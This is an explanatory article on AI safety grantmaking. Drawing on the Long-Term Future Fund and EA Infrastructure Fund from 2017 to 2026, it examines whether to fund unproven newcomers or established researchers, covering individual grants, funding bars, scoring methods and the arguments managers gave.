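# Funding unproven junior researchers versus established ones in AI safety grantmaking

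## The two funds and what counts as "unproven"

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Philanthropists pay for much of it, and some of their money goes directly to individuals as grants for things like six months of research, a master's degree, or a few thousand dollars' worth of rented computers for one experiment. Grantmakers have to decide how to divide this money between promising newcomers and researchers who have already done good work. Two donor-supported funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), have faced that choice repeatedly since 2019 and published many of their reasons.

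Both funds belong to EA Funds, which is part of a charity called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). EA Funds pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The LTFF made mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, above all from AI, until it closed in August 2026. The EAIF supports projects that help other people do useful work, such as training, events and research internships. Each fund has relied on a handful of managers, most of them part-time, to evaluate applications and vote on them.

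In this debate, an unproven researcher is an applicant without a track record, and an established researcher is one with a track record. A track record means past work that an evaluator can inspect and that is of the same kind as the proposed work.

### How the LTFF came to fund individuals

The LTFF opened in 2017 with Nick Beckstead as its only decision-maker, and he gave mostly to organisations already well known in the field. The grant list in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) is typical. From the LTFF, Beckstead recommended $488,994 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety research groups; $174,021 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills; $162,537 for CEA; and $91,450 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Thanking its donors that summer, MIRI (2018) called Beckstead the fund's "departing administrator".

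Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka took over and signed the November 2018 decisions together. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) report, in their first round they gave $95,500 to four grantees, "a mix of newer and more established projects", and passed over other promising applications because they had no time to evaluate them.

The change is clear in the following round, for which the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists 21 grants worth $875,150. Three organisations (CFAR, MIRI and Ought, a nonprofit that tried out alignment ideas in real applications) received $250,000 between them. The other $625,150 went to 18 named people in sums of $10,000 to $70,000. Most wanted to pay for their own time, though a few were applying on behalf of a group, such as the organisers of a research camp. The managers voted independently,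 then discussed the grants, and whoever was keenest on a grant usually wrote up the reasons. CEA made the final decision and refused one recommendation because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals.

These grants appealed in large part because few other funders at the time would give someone, say, $20,000 to find out whether they could do alignment research. In 2021 the LTFF dropped its three fixed rounds a year and let anyone apply at any time.

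The managers typically gave the fund between three and ten hours a week. This was partly deliberate, because the LTFF preferred the judgement of people who worked mainly in research, policy or running organisations. It also left them very little time to assess an unknown applicant. Both funds had ties to the field's largest donor, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Their chairs also worked there until 2023, according to EA Funds' announcement that they would step down, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022.

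The EAIF reaches junior researchers less directly. In early 2021 a new committee made 26 grants from 58 applications, not counting those it rejected at first sight. One of the largest was $248,300 to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, mainly to pay nine research interns (EA Infrastructure Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). The managers judged the organisation, which had a long record of steady output, and left it to choose and supervise the interns. The same round also funded some individual scholars, including a doctoral student in philosophy who received $88,557. Direct support for individuals has since shrunk to almost nothing. *Marginal funding at EAIF* (Besceli, 2025) classed $9,000 of the $1.4 million that the EAIF gave in 2024 as individual funding. Most of the evidence on unproven researchers therefore comes from the LTFF.

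### Growth and selectivity

The LTFF grew quickly after 2020, and the share of applications it funded rose and then fell.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Share funded | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16.1% | about $1.3 million |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30.0% | about $9.1 million |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 approved | 19.3% | $6.3 million recommended |

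These rates cover all applicants, from students asking for a first stipend to organisations, event organisers and researchers with long publication lists, so the table doesn't show a newcomer's chances. The rates also depend on which applications are counted. For the last of these periods, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported 19.3% for all applications but 23.7% excluding desk rejections, which are applications a fund turns down without a full evaluation. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an acceptance rate of 37.4% for January 2022 to April 2023, well above the table's 30.0% for a mostly overlapping period. The two figures probably treat pending or withdrawn applications differently.

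Much of the movement came from the supply of money and had little to do with the quality of applicants. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the same causes, collapsed in November 2022. The LTFF raised its funding bar, the lowest score at which it would make a grant, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. The bar rose several more times as the fund ran short of money, peaked around September 2023, and was back to roughly its early-2023 level by the spring of 2024. The managers could therefore have rejected a proposal in mid-2023 that they would have funded a year earlier.

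### Four meanings of "junior"

"Junior" covers at least four properties, though discussions of these grants tend to treat it as one. An applicant may be young. They may be new to the field, whatever they have achieved elsewhere. They may have no public output that an evaluator can read or run. Or they may have no institutional backing, meaning no employer or supervisor who has already vetted them and would notice if the work stalled.

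The four often go together, but a grantmaker has reason to treat them differently. "Unproven" properly describes missing output, which is a problem of evidence. Missing an institution is more a problem of income and supervision. Newness to the field lies somewhere in between, because a good record in physics or software engineering is some evidence of ability but weaker evidence of judgement on AI risk. A grantmaker can infer little from age alone. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* includes, among its examples of people who might receive support to change careers, a final-year undergraduate who wants to start a doctorate in machine learning and a professor who wants a sabbatical year to explore AI safety. Both may be new to the field, though only the undergraduate is likely to be young.

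Three LTFF grants from 2019 show how badly a single label fits.

Shahar Avin received $40,000 in the April round to expand his work on scenario role-play, in which participants act out possible futures for AI, and to improve the pipeline for new researchers. Matt Wage explained in two sentences that the managers thought well of Avin's past work, citing one report in particular, and that several people they trusted had recommended him. On the evidence that mattered to the managers, Avin was an established researcher, and they evidently felt little need to say more. But part of the money was to hire a research assistant. A grant to someone established can therefore pay for someone junior, chosen by the senior person, much as Rethink Priorities did with its interns.

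Jess Whittlestone is harder to classify. She was already known for her work on AI policy when the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave her $75,080, the largest grant of its August round, to study the links between short-term and long-term AI policy "while skilling up in technical ML" (machine learning). She had a public record of policy research but was a beginner in machine learning, so that part of the award resembled an upskilling grant, which pays someone to learn in the hope of research later. The same round included two awards purely for building technical skills, of $10,000 and $23,000, to people earlier in their careers. The projects differed, so the sums are not strictly comparable, but Whittlestone's grant shows that someone paid to learn is not always unproven.

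Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 in April for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. She had belonged for several years to the network of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), but she had no institutional position, having recently left the research group AI Impacts, and was looking for a new one. Habryka gave two reasons for the grant. The first was that it is easier to find a new place for someone who has already shown skill and earned trust than to start with a stranger, who may need years to do the same. The second was that good researchers between jobs need enough money to look around properly, or they have to prioritise short-term income.

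McCaslin had published research, and the little Habryka had read looked promising and thorough, but he wrote that this brief assessment was not why he recommended the grant. If she applied again in six months to continue solo research, he would want to spend much more time on her output. Whether an applicant counts as unproven depends on what the evaluator has had time to read as well as what the applicant has done, and for a part-time manager with many applications, reading time can be the tighter limit. In this case, Habryka's familiarity with McCaslin made up for his limited reading, but a stranger with the same publications would have had to rely on someone reading them.

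### The funds and their neighbours in 2025 and 2026

The LTFF no longer exists in its old form. In August 2026 its head, Caleb Parikh, announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers were stepping back. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance would go to existing applications and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor. The fund had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total and a little over $40,000 each on average.

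Parikh, speaking only for himself, gave several reasons. He and his colleagues had other work they thought was more valuable. He doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views about the field. Many of the grants that had excited him most, including grants to individuals, were legally awkward for CEA, and he noticed himself adjusting what he would consider as a result. Also, few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 other grantmakers ran large programmes, including some for people changing careers.

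The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team under Lowe Lundin. It makes grants to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, and takes applications at any time. Its emphasis differs from the LTFF's. EA Funds argued in its launch announcement that the field already has "a lot of machinery for finding and developing people" and much less for starting organisations that could employ them. The unproven applicants the new fund most wants may turn out to be first-time founders more often than aspiring researchers. It is too early to tell. The fund promised its first quarterly report by the end of 2026, and Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says it has not yet evaluated the fund.

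Most of the LTFF's leftover money was to pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started in 2026. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow. The first round was to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and individuals were eligible. The LTFF transferred almost all the applications whose applicants had agreed to share them. The EAIF continues to operate. It had made 34 grants worth $2.4 million by the time of Besceli's 2025 update, and in August 2026 it was still advertising for a new head.

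These sums are small compared with Coefficient Giving's. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose numbers are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and the LTFF's recent scale at about $3 million a year. Coefficient Giving supports newcomers through its career development programme, which pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration. The programme is open to people at any career stage and in any country. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, plus a budget and a CV. They must show that they have thought critically about how their plan could lead to useful work, and that they could not get equivalent money elsewhere.

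Open applications are only part of what Coefficient Giving does, and its AI teams have been spending less staff time on them. In May 2026, a grantmaker there wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the teams expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year and were putting more effort into identifying gaps and recruiting strong founders to fill them. They had closed one of their open calls for proposals to free up staff for this work.

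BlueDot Impact is probably the funder that now most resembles the early LTFF. It began as a training organisation and started making grants in 2026. Its career transition grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, support people who move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* asks for evidence that applicants are "already moving", but those without a sample of AI safety work may offer strong work from another field instead. The organisation's "rapid grants", of up to $20,000, pay for a project, an event or a test of an idea. According to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, the organisation has so far awarded $5.3 million in 84 career transition grants and $4.3 million in 1,359 rapid grants. That is already more grants than the LTFF made in nine years, though the average rapid grant, about $3,200, would not support anyone for long.

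## The arguments for backing potential and for backing past work

The managers of the two funds disagreed about funding newcomers. They gave many of their reasons in two public question-and-answer sessions, one held by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) in December 2020 and the other by the EA Infrastructure Fund in June 2021. In the first session, Adam Gleave, an AI researcher who was then an LTFF manager, gave many of the arguments for funding newcomers. He also gave many of the arguments against leaving them to work alone.

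### Why a fund might prefer newcomers

The broadest argument is hits-based giving, the idea that a few large successes can make up for the other grants, even if most of them fail. Gleave said that the LTFF worked this way and would back projects "that are likely not to work out". EA Funds takes the same approach with the LTFF's successor, expecting most grants to return little or nothing and an "occasional home run" to make up for them. Zhang and colleagues explain that in close votes, the LTFF leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were neutral, because it thought one person's strong enthusiasm was a better guide to a potential hit than everyone's mild approval.

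Established researchers can also produce hits, and may be more likely to, so this argument doesn't by itself favour newcomers. It also doesn't show that a fund should make many bets. Buck Shlegeris, an EAIF manager, thought that more than half of his impact came from the quarter of his grants that he would have picked in advance as the best. If a grantmaker can recognise the best bets beforehand, the weaker ones add little, and Shlegeris said he would rather make 30% fewer grants and save the money. Gleave was cautious for a different reason, which was that he assumed most projects would do nothing for the long-term future. He therefore predicted a low value for any grant without a clear case, and noted that this led to much the same decisions as risk aversion.

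Another argument concerns counterfactual value, the good a grant does beyond what would have happened without it. If established researchers can find money elsewhere, a grant to one of them may only save another funder the expense. Oliver Habryka said in 2020 that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and that many donors disliked giving to individuals because the gifts were not tax-deductible. He therefore preferred small grants to individuals, but added that much more of the LTFF's money would go to established organisations if the large funders did not exist.

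Grantmakers can easily overstate how likely other funders are to pay. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, hosted by Linchuan Zhang, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker put the overlap between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and applicants to Open Philanthropy's own programmes at around 10%. Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical safety work at the time, and its grantmakers were extremely short of time, so a good researcher could miss out because nobody there had looked at the proposal. The argument that others will pay can also count against newcomers. Michelle Hutchinson, another EAIF manager, thought it fairly likely that someone else would fund anything particularly promising she turned down, and that applies to an outstanding beginner as much as to anyone.

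By 2026, both junior and established researchers had more places to apply. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists planned 2026 giving of $20 million to $40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100 million from Macroscopic Ventures, and newcomers can apply to the career programmes at Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact. A fund can no longer assume that an unproven applicant has nowhere else to apply.

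Gleave's most distinctive argument, made in the Long-Term Future Fund session, was that grants can help people whom employers consider too risky to hire. He said employers are right to avoid risky hires, because firing people damages morale, and internships and probation periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. Someone who might be excellent but might also be poor therefore often gets no offer. A grant can pay for a period of independent work, which gives employers a portfolio to judge. The fund takes a risk that the employer would not, and if the person does well, the employer gets most of the benefit.

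The trial's weakness is that it is unlike the job. Gleave himself thought it hard to do great work independently, so a thin portfolio after six months alone might reflect the lack of a supervisor more than a lack of ability. A strong portfolio is much better evidence about the researcher's ability. De-risking should work best for people who already need little guidance, who may not be the ones who most need a first chance.

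### Does the bridge still lead anywhere?

De-risking assumes that a job will eventually be available. Gleave estimated in 2020 that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while mentoring new staff adequately. A larger pool of applicants would help them choose better people but would not necessarily lead to more hires. He saw grants to individuals partly as a way to support talented people until organisations had room for them. His median guess was that organisations would start growing faster than the supply of talent roughly between the end of 2023 and the end of 2027, and he expected individual grants to become a smaller share of the total.

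The overall growth figures look consistent with his range. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put growth at 21% a year for full-time-equivalent technical staff and 24% for technical organisations. But these figures are a poor test of how fast one organisation can grow. The dataset has only a founding date and one staff estimate for each organisation, so the growth curve seems to reflect mainly when organisations opened. Critics also pointed out that McAleese had missed organisations and undercounted staff. One said his own research centre had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese had listed 10.

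*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring needs in spring 2026, provides better evidence. It found that senior researchers able to mentor juniors were still scarce. Many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, yet the review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish in 2026. A year earlier, McAleese had counted only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the entire field, technical and non-technical. The two counts measure different things, but organisations growing by around 20% or 30% seem unlikely to be able to absorb that many people.

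The limit on mentoring probably still holds in 2026, but the conclusion Gleave drew from it looks weaker. Employers short of mentors were choosing people who could contribute with little supervision, and the review predicted that advances in AI would further reduce the need for juniors. A newcomer who spends a year on grants may find that employers now want several years' experience. EA Funds has responded by giving more priority to starting organisations, which would at least create jobs, though new organisations need senior people too.

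### Why a fund might prefer past work

Gleave also argued that people learn research by apprenticeship. The only successful methods he had seen were doctorates, residencies and working in a team of more experienced researchers. He noted that technology start-ups can grow quickly because they don't have to teach each new hire to program. Senior researchers could take on more people with help from assistants, but he doubted that this would more than double the growth rate. He thought most juniors would do best to take a doctorate on any AI topic with a good supervisor and then move to safety work, even though the field would have to wait three to five years for them. He would still fund someone to work alone, but only if there was a compelling case that no organisation would suit them.

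One participant in the session replied that the founders of the existing safety organisations had had no safety mentors, and that newcomers now had more support than those founders did. This shows that some people can manage without an apprenticeship, but it is weak evidence about the average applicant because it leaves out people who tried the same thing and gave up. Other managers worried instead that academia and other established institutions reward the wrong work, and they were more willing to fund independent work. Another participant added that graduate school can be demotivating and bad for mental health, so an apprenticeship has drawbacks too.

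Shlegeris raised a harder objection. When someone asked for a salary to research a question he thought they would not be good at, he usually said no. More than the expected value of the research, his concern was that it was unhealthy, in various ways, for effective altruism "to fund people to flail around unsuccessfully". He did not specify the ways, but some are easy to suggest. The grantee may lose a year that could have gone into a degree or a job with a manager, and may take the lack of results as evidence that they lack ability. The community may end up with many people who depend on grants and have few other prospects. If these harms are real, the usual defence of hits-based giving is incomplete, because failed grants do harm beyond the money spent.

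The harm depends on the setting. Zhang and colleagues report that when the LTFF considered paying for a student's master's degree in computer science at Stanford, the managers judged the personal risks lower than those of independent research because universities offer more social support. The student would also still get a degree after an unsuccessful year.

Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, argued that if a fund routinely pays for mediocre work, applicants have little reason to aim for outstanding work. The same applies to established researchers if a fund renews their grants on reputation alone. But a low standard probably harms newcomers more, because they are still learning what the field considers good.

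One LTFF manager, asked hypothetically how to spend $1 billion without passing it to other grantmakers, proposed rewarding past work on a large scale. The manager would find the 20 people who seemed to be doing the best work on the long-term future and give each at least $10 million, so that they could "build an exoskeleton around them" and produce more. Perhaps another $100 million would go to prizes for people who had already done great good, because the world rewards so few of them. These were admittedly rough guesses, and the plan still included about $40 million over a decade for the LTFF's usual kind of grants. Gleave made a similar point about organisations: even those that nobody considers short of money might achieve 10–20% more if they spent twice as much on their staff. That is a modest gain for the price, and such spending makes most sense when money is plentiful and good judgement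 is scarce.

Prizes and back payments could also reward newcomers once they have produced something. A participant in the EAIF session complained that someone who starts a project without funding bears the full cost if it fails and at best breaks even if it succeeds. Shlegeris was open to reimbursing past expenses. Vollmer liked the idea too, but warned that such payments are harder to justify to regulators as charitable. But only people with savings can afford to work first and be paid later.

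Defenders of newcomers can reasonably argue that a lack of jobs or offers is weak evidence of a lack of talent. A participant in the 2020 session argued that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was not a strong signal. Asya Bergal, another LTFF manager, agreed and gave this as one reason for her interest in funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed too, saying he often saw doctoral programmes in AI reject extremely talented people who he was sure would have had an offer a few years earlier. The 2026 hiring review supports them, since even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well and reviewers have little time for each application. But a grantmaker still needs a positive reason to choose one rejected applicant over another.

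### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and "units" measure the good the research does. A fund has $90,000. It can support one established researcher whose work is worth 3 units, but there is a two-thirds chance that someone else would fund that work, so the grant adds only 1 unit on average. Or it can give $30,000 each to three newcomers whom nobody else would fund. Each has a 10% chance of producing 6 units and otherwise produces nothing. Together, these three grants add 3 × 0.1 × 6 = 1.8 units on average, which is more than the grant to the established researcher adds.

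If each failure does 0.3 units of harm, by wasting a year or taking up other people's time, the three newcomers lose their advantage. On average 2.7 of them fail, doing 0.81 units of harm and reducing the total to 0.99.

Even if failure is harmless, the newcomers lose their lead if their chance of success drops below about 5.6%, if the chance that someone else would fund them rises above about 44%, or if the established researcher's chance of finding other money falls below 40%. Grantmakers who disagree about newcomers may therefore share the same values and differ only in their estimates of a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

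Renewals strengthen the case for newcomers, because the fund can stop funding those who failed. Suppose a newcomer who has succeeded once has an even chance of producing another 6 units with a second $30,000. On average, only 0.3 of the three newcomers will have succeeded, so renewing the successes costs $9,000 and adds about 0.86 units after allowing for harm from failed renewals. This brings the total expected value to about 1.85 units for $99,000, compared with 1.1 units from spending the same amount on established researchers. But by then the successful newcomers have track records, and other funders may want them. If two-thirds would have found money elsewhere, the renewals add only about 0.29 units, which reduces the newcomers' total to about 1.28 units, still slightly more than the established researchers' 1.1.

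The LTFF's policy followed this logic to some extent. Gleave said that the bar tended to be higher for renewals than for first grants, because the fund took a chance on the first grant and did not want to keep funding something that was clearly not working. The fund also evaluated renewal applicants' past work in detail, which it could not do for every small grant. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, first received a grant in April 2019 and received a renewal in late 2020. Most grants paid for a career change or a single project, so Gleave did not expect them to lead to a second grant.

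This selectivity is hard on grantees. A participant worried that people would return to more secure work when their money ran out, and Habryka shared the concern. He was trying to predict which projects could win long-term support from other funders and to help them win it. A short grant may also end before the research produces results, so the fund cannot tell a slow success from a failure.

### Donors, scarce money and the bar

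A fund that spends donors' money also has to consider what they will accept. Hutchinson wanted EAIF grants to be "at least somewhat explicable to the majority of its donors", so she was more hesitant about speculative grants than she would have been with her own money. Another manager found this slightly too strict and thought that a clear majority of donors should endorse how the fund makes decisions, but that a minority of grants could remain hard to explain. Vollmer tried to ignore donors' reactions at first, because the fund could always refer an unusual grant to a private funder.

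Gleave reported that the LTFF received about twice as many complaints about taking too much risk as about taking too little, but cautioned that the people who wrote in might not be typical donors. This pressure probably favours established researchers, because a fund can justify grants to them by pointing to published work, while the case for a newcomer often rests on private impressions that donors cannot check.

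Shortage of money had a more visible effect. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) scored applications from −5 to +5. The average score needed for a grant rose from 2.0 to 2.5 after FTX collapsed in November 2022, and was 2.9 by August 2023. That month Zhang and Caleb Parikh published the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which describes fictional grants modelled on real applications and groups them by how much the fund would have to raise over six months to afford them.

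| Raised over six months | Approximate threshold | An example of what the extra money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | well above 2.9 | A year's research by a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science ($55,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
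| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD graduate whose earlier training grant had no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research ($40,000) |

Some newcomers still get funded as the bar rises. The physics student is new to the field but cheap to fund, and so fits within a budget that excludes the more expensive master's graduate. A higher bar most affects applicants with good general credentials but no compelling project. Zhang described a typical case as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who shows interest and above-average competence but "nothing exceptional". The median application of this kind would have just passed the bar before November 2022 and fallen a little short afterwards.

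Applicants also had to wait longer. In September 2023 the LTFF was holding applications that would have passed the old bar while it looked for more money or another funder. The delay matters more to applicants who have no salary.

Other funders were also raising their standards. Open Philanthropy estimated in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that about 55% of its grantmaking over the previous 18 months would have met its new bar. One of the EAIF's managers wrote in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* that the fund was still leaving good projects unfunded or underfunded at the start of 2024. When money is short everywhere, established researchers are less likely to find it elsewhere. This weakens the counterfactual argument for funding newcomers at a time when a fund also has less money to risk on them.

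### Newcomers inside an organisation

A fund can avoid some of these problems by paying an organisation to take on newcomers. The clearest example is the EAIF's $248,300 grant to Rethink Priorities for interns, which the fund could judge on the organisation's track record rather than the interns' own. The interns would get supervision and colleagues, and donors could understand the grant without knowing who the interns were.

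The grant was less of a bargain than it first appeared. The EAIF had announced nine interns, equivalent to seven full-time staff. In the EA Funds session, someone from Rethink Priorities corrected this to seven interns for three months each, or about 1.8 full-time staff, and added that not all the money was for their pay. At the stated $23 to $25 an hour, their wages would total roughly $90,000 at most. The rest had to cover other things, including research on the strategy of the effective altruism movement, so dividing the grant by the number of interns doesn't give the cost of training one.

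The shortage of mentors also limits this approach, since an organisation can take only as many newcomers as its senior staff can supervise. Zhang, who then worked at Rethink Priorities but was speaking for himself, asked how much of an internship's value came from the training and how much from being selected, which later employers could treat as a signal. If most of it came from selection, he suggested, staff time might be better spent designing work trials for applicants.

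## How grantmakers judge people with little to show

When a fund pays a newcomer directly, its managers need some substitute for a track record, and much depends on how well they choose it. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Adam Gleave roughly estimated what he would pay for an extra hour of work from the median junior AI safety researcher. He would be very excited to pay $50, would weakly favour paying $100, and would lean against paying $200. But he could easily go four times higher or lower depending on the candidate, so he might value one junior researcher's hour at sixteen times another's.

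The payout reports from 2019 show best how managers made these judgements, because they explained their reasons and doubts at unusual length.

### What the managers looked at in 2019

Alex Turner received $30,000 in April 2019. He was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who supported himself by teaching, and he wanted at least one term free from teaching to do alignment research. He had already done some work on measuring an AI system's effect on its surroundings so that designers can limit it. But Oliver Habryka recommended the grant mainly because he admired how Turner worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers. He had asked early on for advice about what to study, and had started on open problems before finishing the usual background reading.

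Habryka thought that work on impact measures was very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems, and several other researchers had told him the same. Others whose judgement he trusted were enthusiastic, and he mostly deferred to them. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund report that he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one this large, without their endorsement.

A grantmaker who judges people by their method can back someone whose conclusions he rejects, which is useful in a field where experts disagree about which problems matter. But someone with excellent habits can still spend years on an unfruitful problem, so Habryka also needed other people's opinions of the results. He could see Turner's method only because Turner had studied in public, on a site Habryka worked on.

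Stag Lynn received $23,000 in August 2019 to spend a year improving his skills in areas such as programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory. He had won a gold medal at the 2015 Latvian Olympiad in Mathematics and done well in other contests. Habryka called success in such contests "one of the best predictors we have" of progress on the core issues in AI safety. He had explained why in the Long-Term Future Fund's April round, when he recommended giving books to Olympiad participants. He believed the contests select strongly for IQ and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity.

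Habryka gave no data for this, and there are reasons for caution. Contest problems have known solutions that a strong student can find in hours, whereas an alignment researcher may spend months working out what the problem is. Good coaching at school also helps students win medals. Still, a medal has one advantage over a reference because strangers set and marked the paper. The managers had other evidence too. Lynn had helped two summer programmes for talented teenagers to choose participants and improve their teaching, and had tried with two others to start an effective altruism group in Latvia. Alex Zhu recommended the grant because of his confidence in Lynn, and admitted that he was not yet clear which projects Lynn would pursue.

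Zhu relied most on conversation. In April 2019 he recommended three $30,000 grants for "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague concepts precise enough to work on. Nikhil Kunapuli was looking to biology for ideas about how complex systems survive change. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given AI system could and could not represent internally, and David Girardo was working on the mathematics of abstraction. Zhu gave almost the same reasons each time. He thought the research direction was promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the applicant. Researchers at MIRI would assess the work.

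A conversation tests understanding because applicants have to answer questions they didn't prepare for. But it also favours fluent talkers, and donors can't check Zhu's impression. MIRI's assessment would help with that, but it would come after the fund had paid, so it could only inform a second grant. MIRI also wasn't a very independent judge, because one of its researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had recommended Girardo for funding, and MIRI itself received $50,000 in the same round. Zhu had better evidence for a similar grant in August, of $30,000 to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, because MIRI had offered him an internship. MIRI would have to supervise him, so it had more reason to be careful than if it were only giving an opinion.

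References are weaker still when the applicant selects them. In the August round, the Long-Term Future Fund considered a productivity coach who had published about 60 testimonials. Habryka largely discounted them because none mentioned anything negative. He preferred the approach of another applicant, who had asked people to write to the fund anonymously.

Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 in April 2019 to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a doctorate. The plan included working through textbooks, programming well-known algorithms from scratch and keeping a public index of safety papers. The fund had already paid Lummis to run an AI safety event, which got good feedback. Even so, Habryka felt less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended that round. He did not know Lummis well and had not had time to follow up the generally positive reviews he had received.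 He accepted "a bit less due diligence" because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

That is sensible if the money is the main thing at risk. But a small grant can still take up a year of the recipient's time, which was Buck Shlegeris's worry about funding people who then flounder. And a fund that makes hundreds of small grants can spend millions on lightly checked applicants. It may have little choice, because managers' time is limited. If six managers each gave five hours a week, they would have about 1,560 hours a year between them. The LTFF received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, so each would get under two hours, including meetings and write-ups.

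### Scores and averages

The managers combined their impressions by scoring applications. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), whose team overlapped with the LTFF's, describes its steps in *Our grantmaking process*. One manager investigates the application, writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5, the same scale as the LTFF's. The other managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The grant passes if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check matters such as charity law, and almost every approved application passes these checks.

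Suppose five managers score an application 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The average is 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6, which passes a bar of 2.5 although only two of the five gave scores above 2.5. The EAIF gave double weight to the lead evaluator's score. If the lead evaluator gave the 5, the average rises to (2 × 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 3.0, which also passes the LTFF's August 2023 bar of 2.9. One manager's strong opposition can also make the application fail. If the last manager gives −3 instead of 1, the two averages fall to 1.8 and about 2.3, both below 2.5.

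An unproven applicant therefore does best with one strong advocate and no strong opponent. If none of the managers knows the applicant, they may all give a cautious 2, and an average of 2 is below the bar.

In practice there were often fewer scores to average. Asya Bergal (2023) wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that by then only one manager looked at most applications, with Bergal as a second reviewer. She felt that the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". This must have made the outcome depend more on which manager received the application.

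### The missing forum writers

In 2019 a commenter on the August grants found it odd that most of the people funded to do independent AI safety research in the April and August rounds seemed to have little or no online presence. Turner and David Manheim seemed to be the only exceptions. The commenter would have been most excited to fund people who posted interesting work on LessWrong, such as John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Ofer G., Morgan Sinclaire and Evan Hubinger, none of whom was on the list of grantees.

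The commenter offered five possible explanations and asked the managers which were right:

1. People who contributed on LessWrong were not applying.
2. The people who worked privately were better.
3. They had stronger credentials, such as prestigious fellowships or mathematics contests.
4. Managers were more receptive to people they met offline, where it was also easier to network.
5. Managers did not follow online discussions closely.

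Habryka thought this was mostly because relatively few active online contributors applied, though he was excited when they did. He might also have disagreed with the commenter about which online contributions were a sign of competence. Some of the grants came about because Zhu networked a lot with people interested in alignment, which selected for somewhat different qualities.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied that most people in the field posted little or nothing on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum. He thought the second and third explanations were somewhat true on average, since people who attended private research retreats were generally better than those who posted. He dismissed the last two, at least for Habryka, whom he expected to be biased towards people who used LessWrong. The commenter guessed that 10 to 20 serious but unpaid researchers never posted.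 The commenter also found it hard to join the private discussions, because they had not been invited to some workshops and others were too expensive to travel to.

One of the five people named also answered. They had applied unsuccessfully in the previous round, when they had posted nothing publicly and submitted what they described as a low-effort application. Their remaining obstacle was a lack of references, because they knew few people in the research community. They posted online partly because it was one of the best ways to get feedback.

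Habryka's answer is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the fourth explanation. If a manager seeks out applicants in person but waits for online writers to apply, the fund will receive more applications from people the manager meets. The fund may therefore have partly caused the low number of applications from LessWrong. Figures on how many active posters applied and how many succeeded would help settle this, but the managers gave none in their replies.

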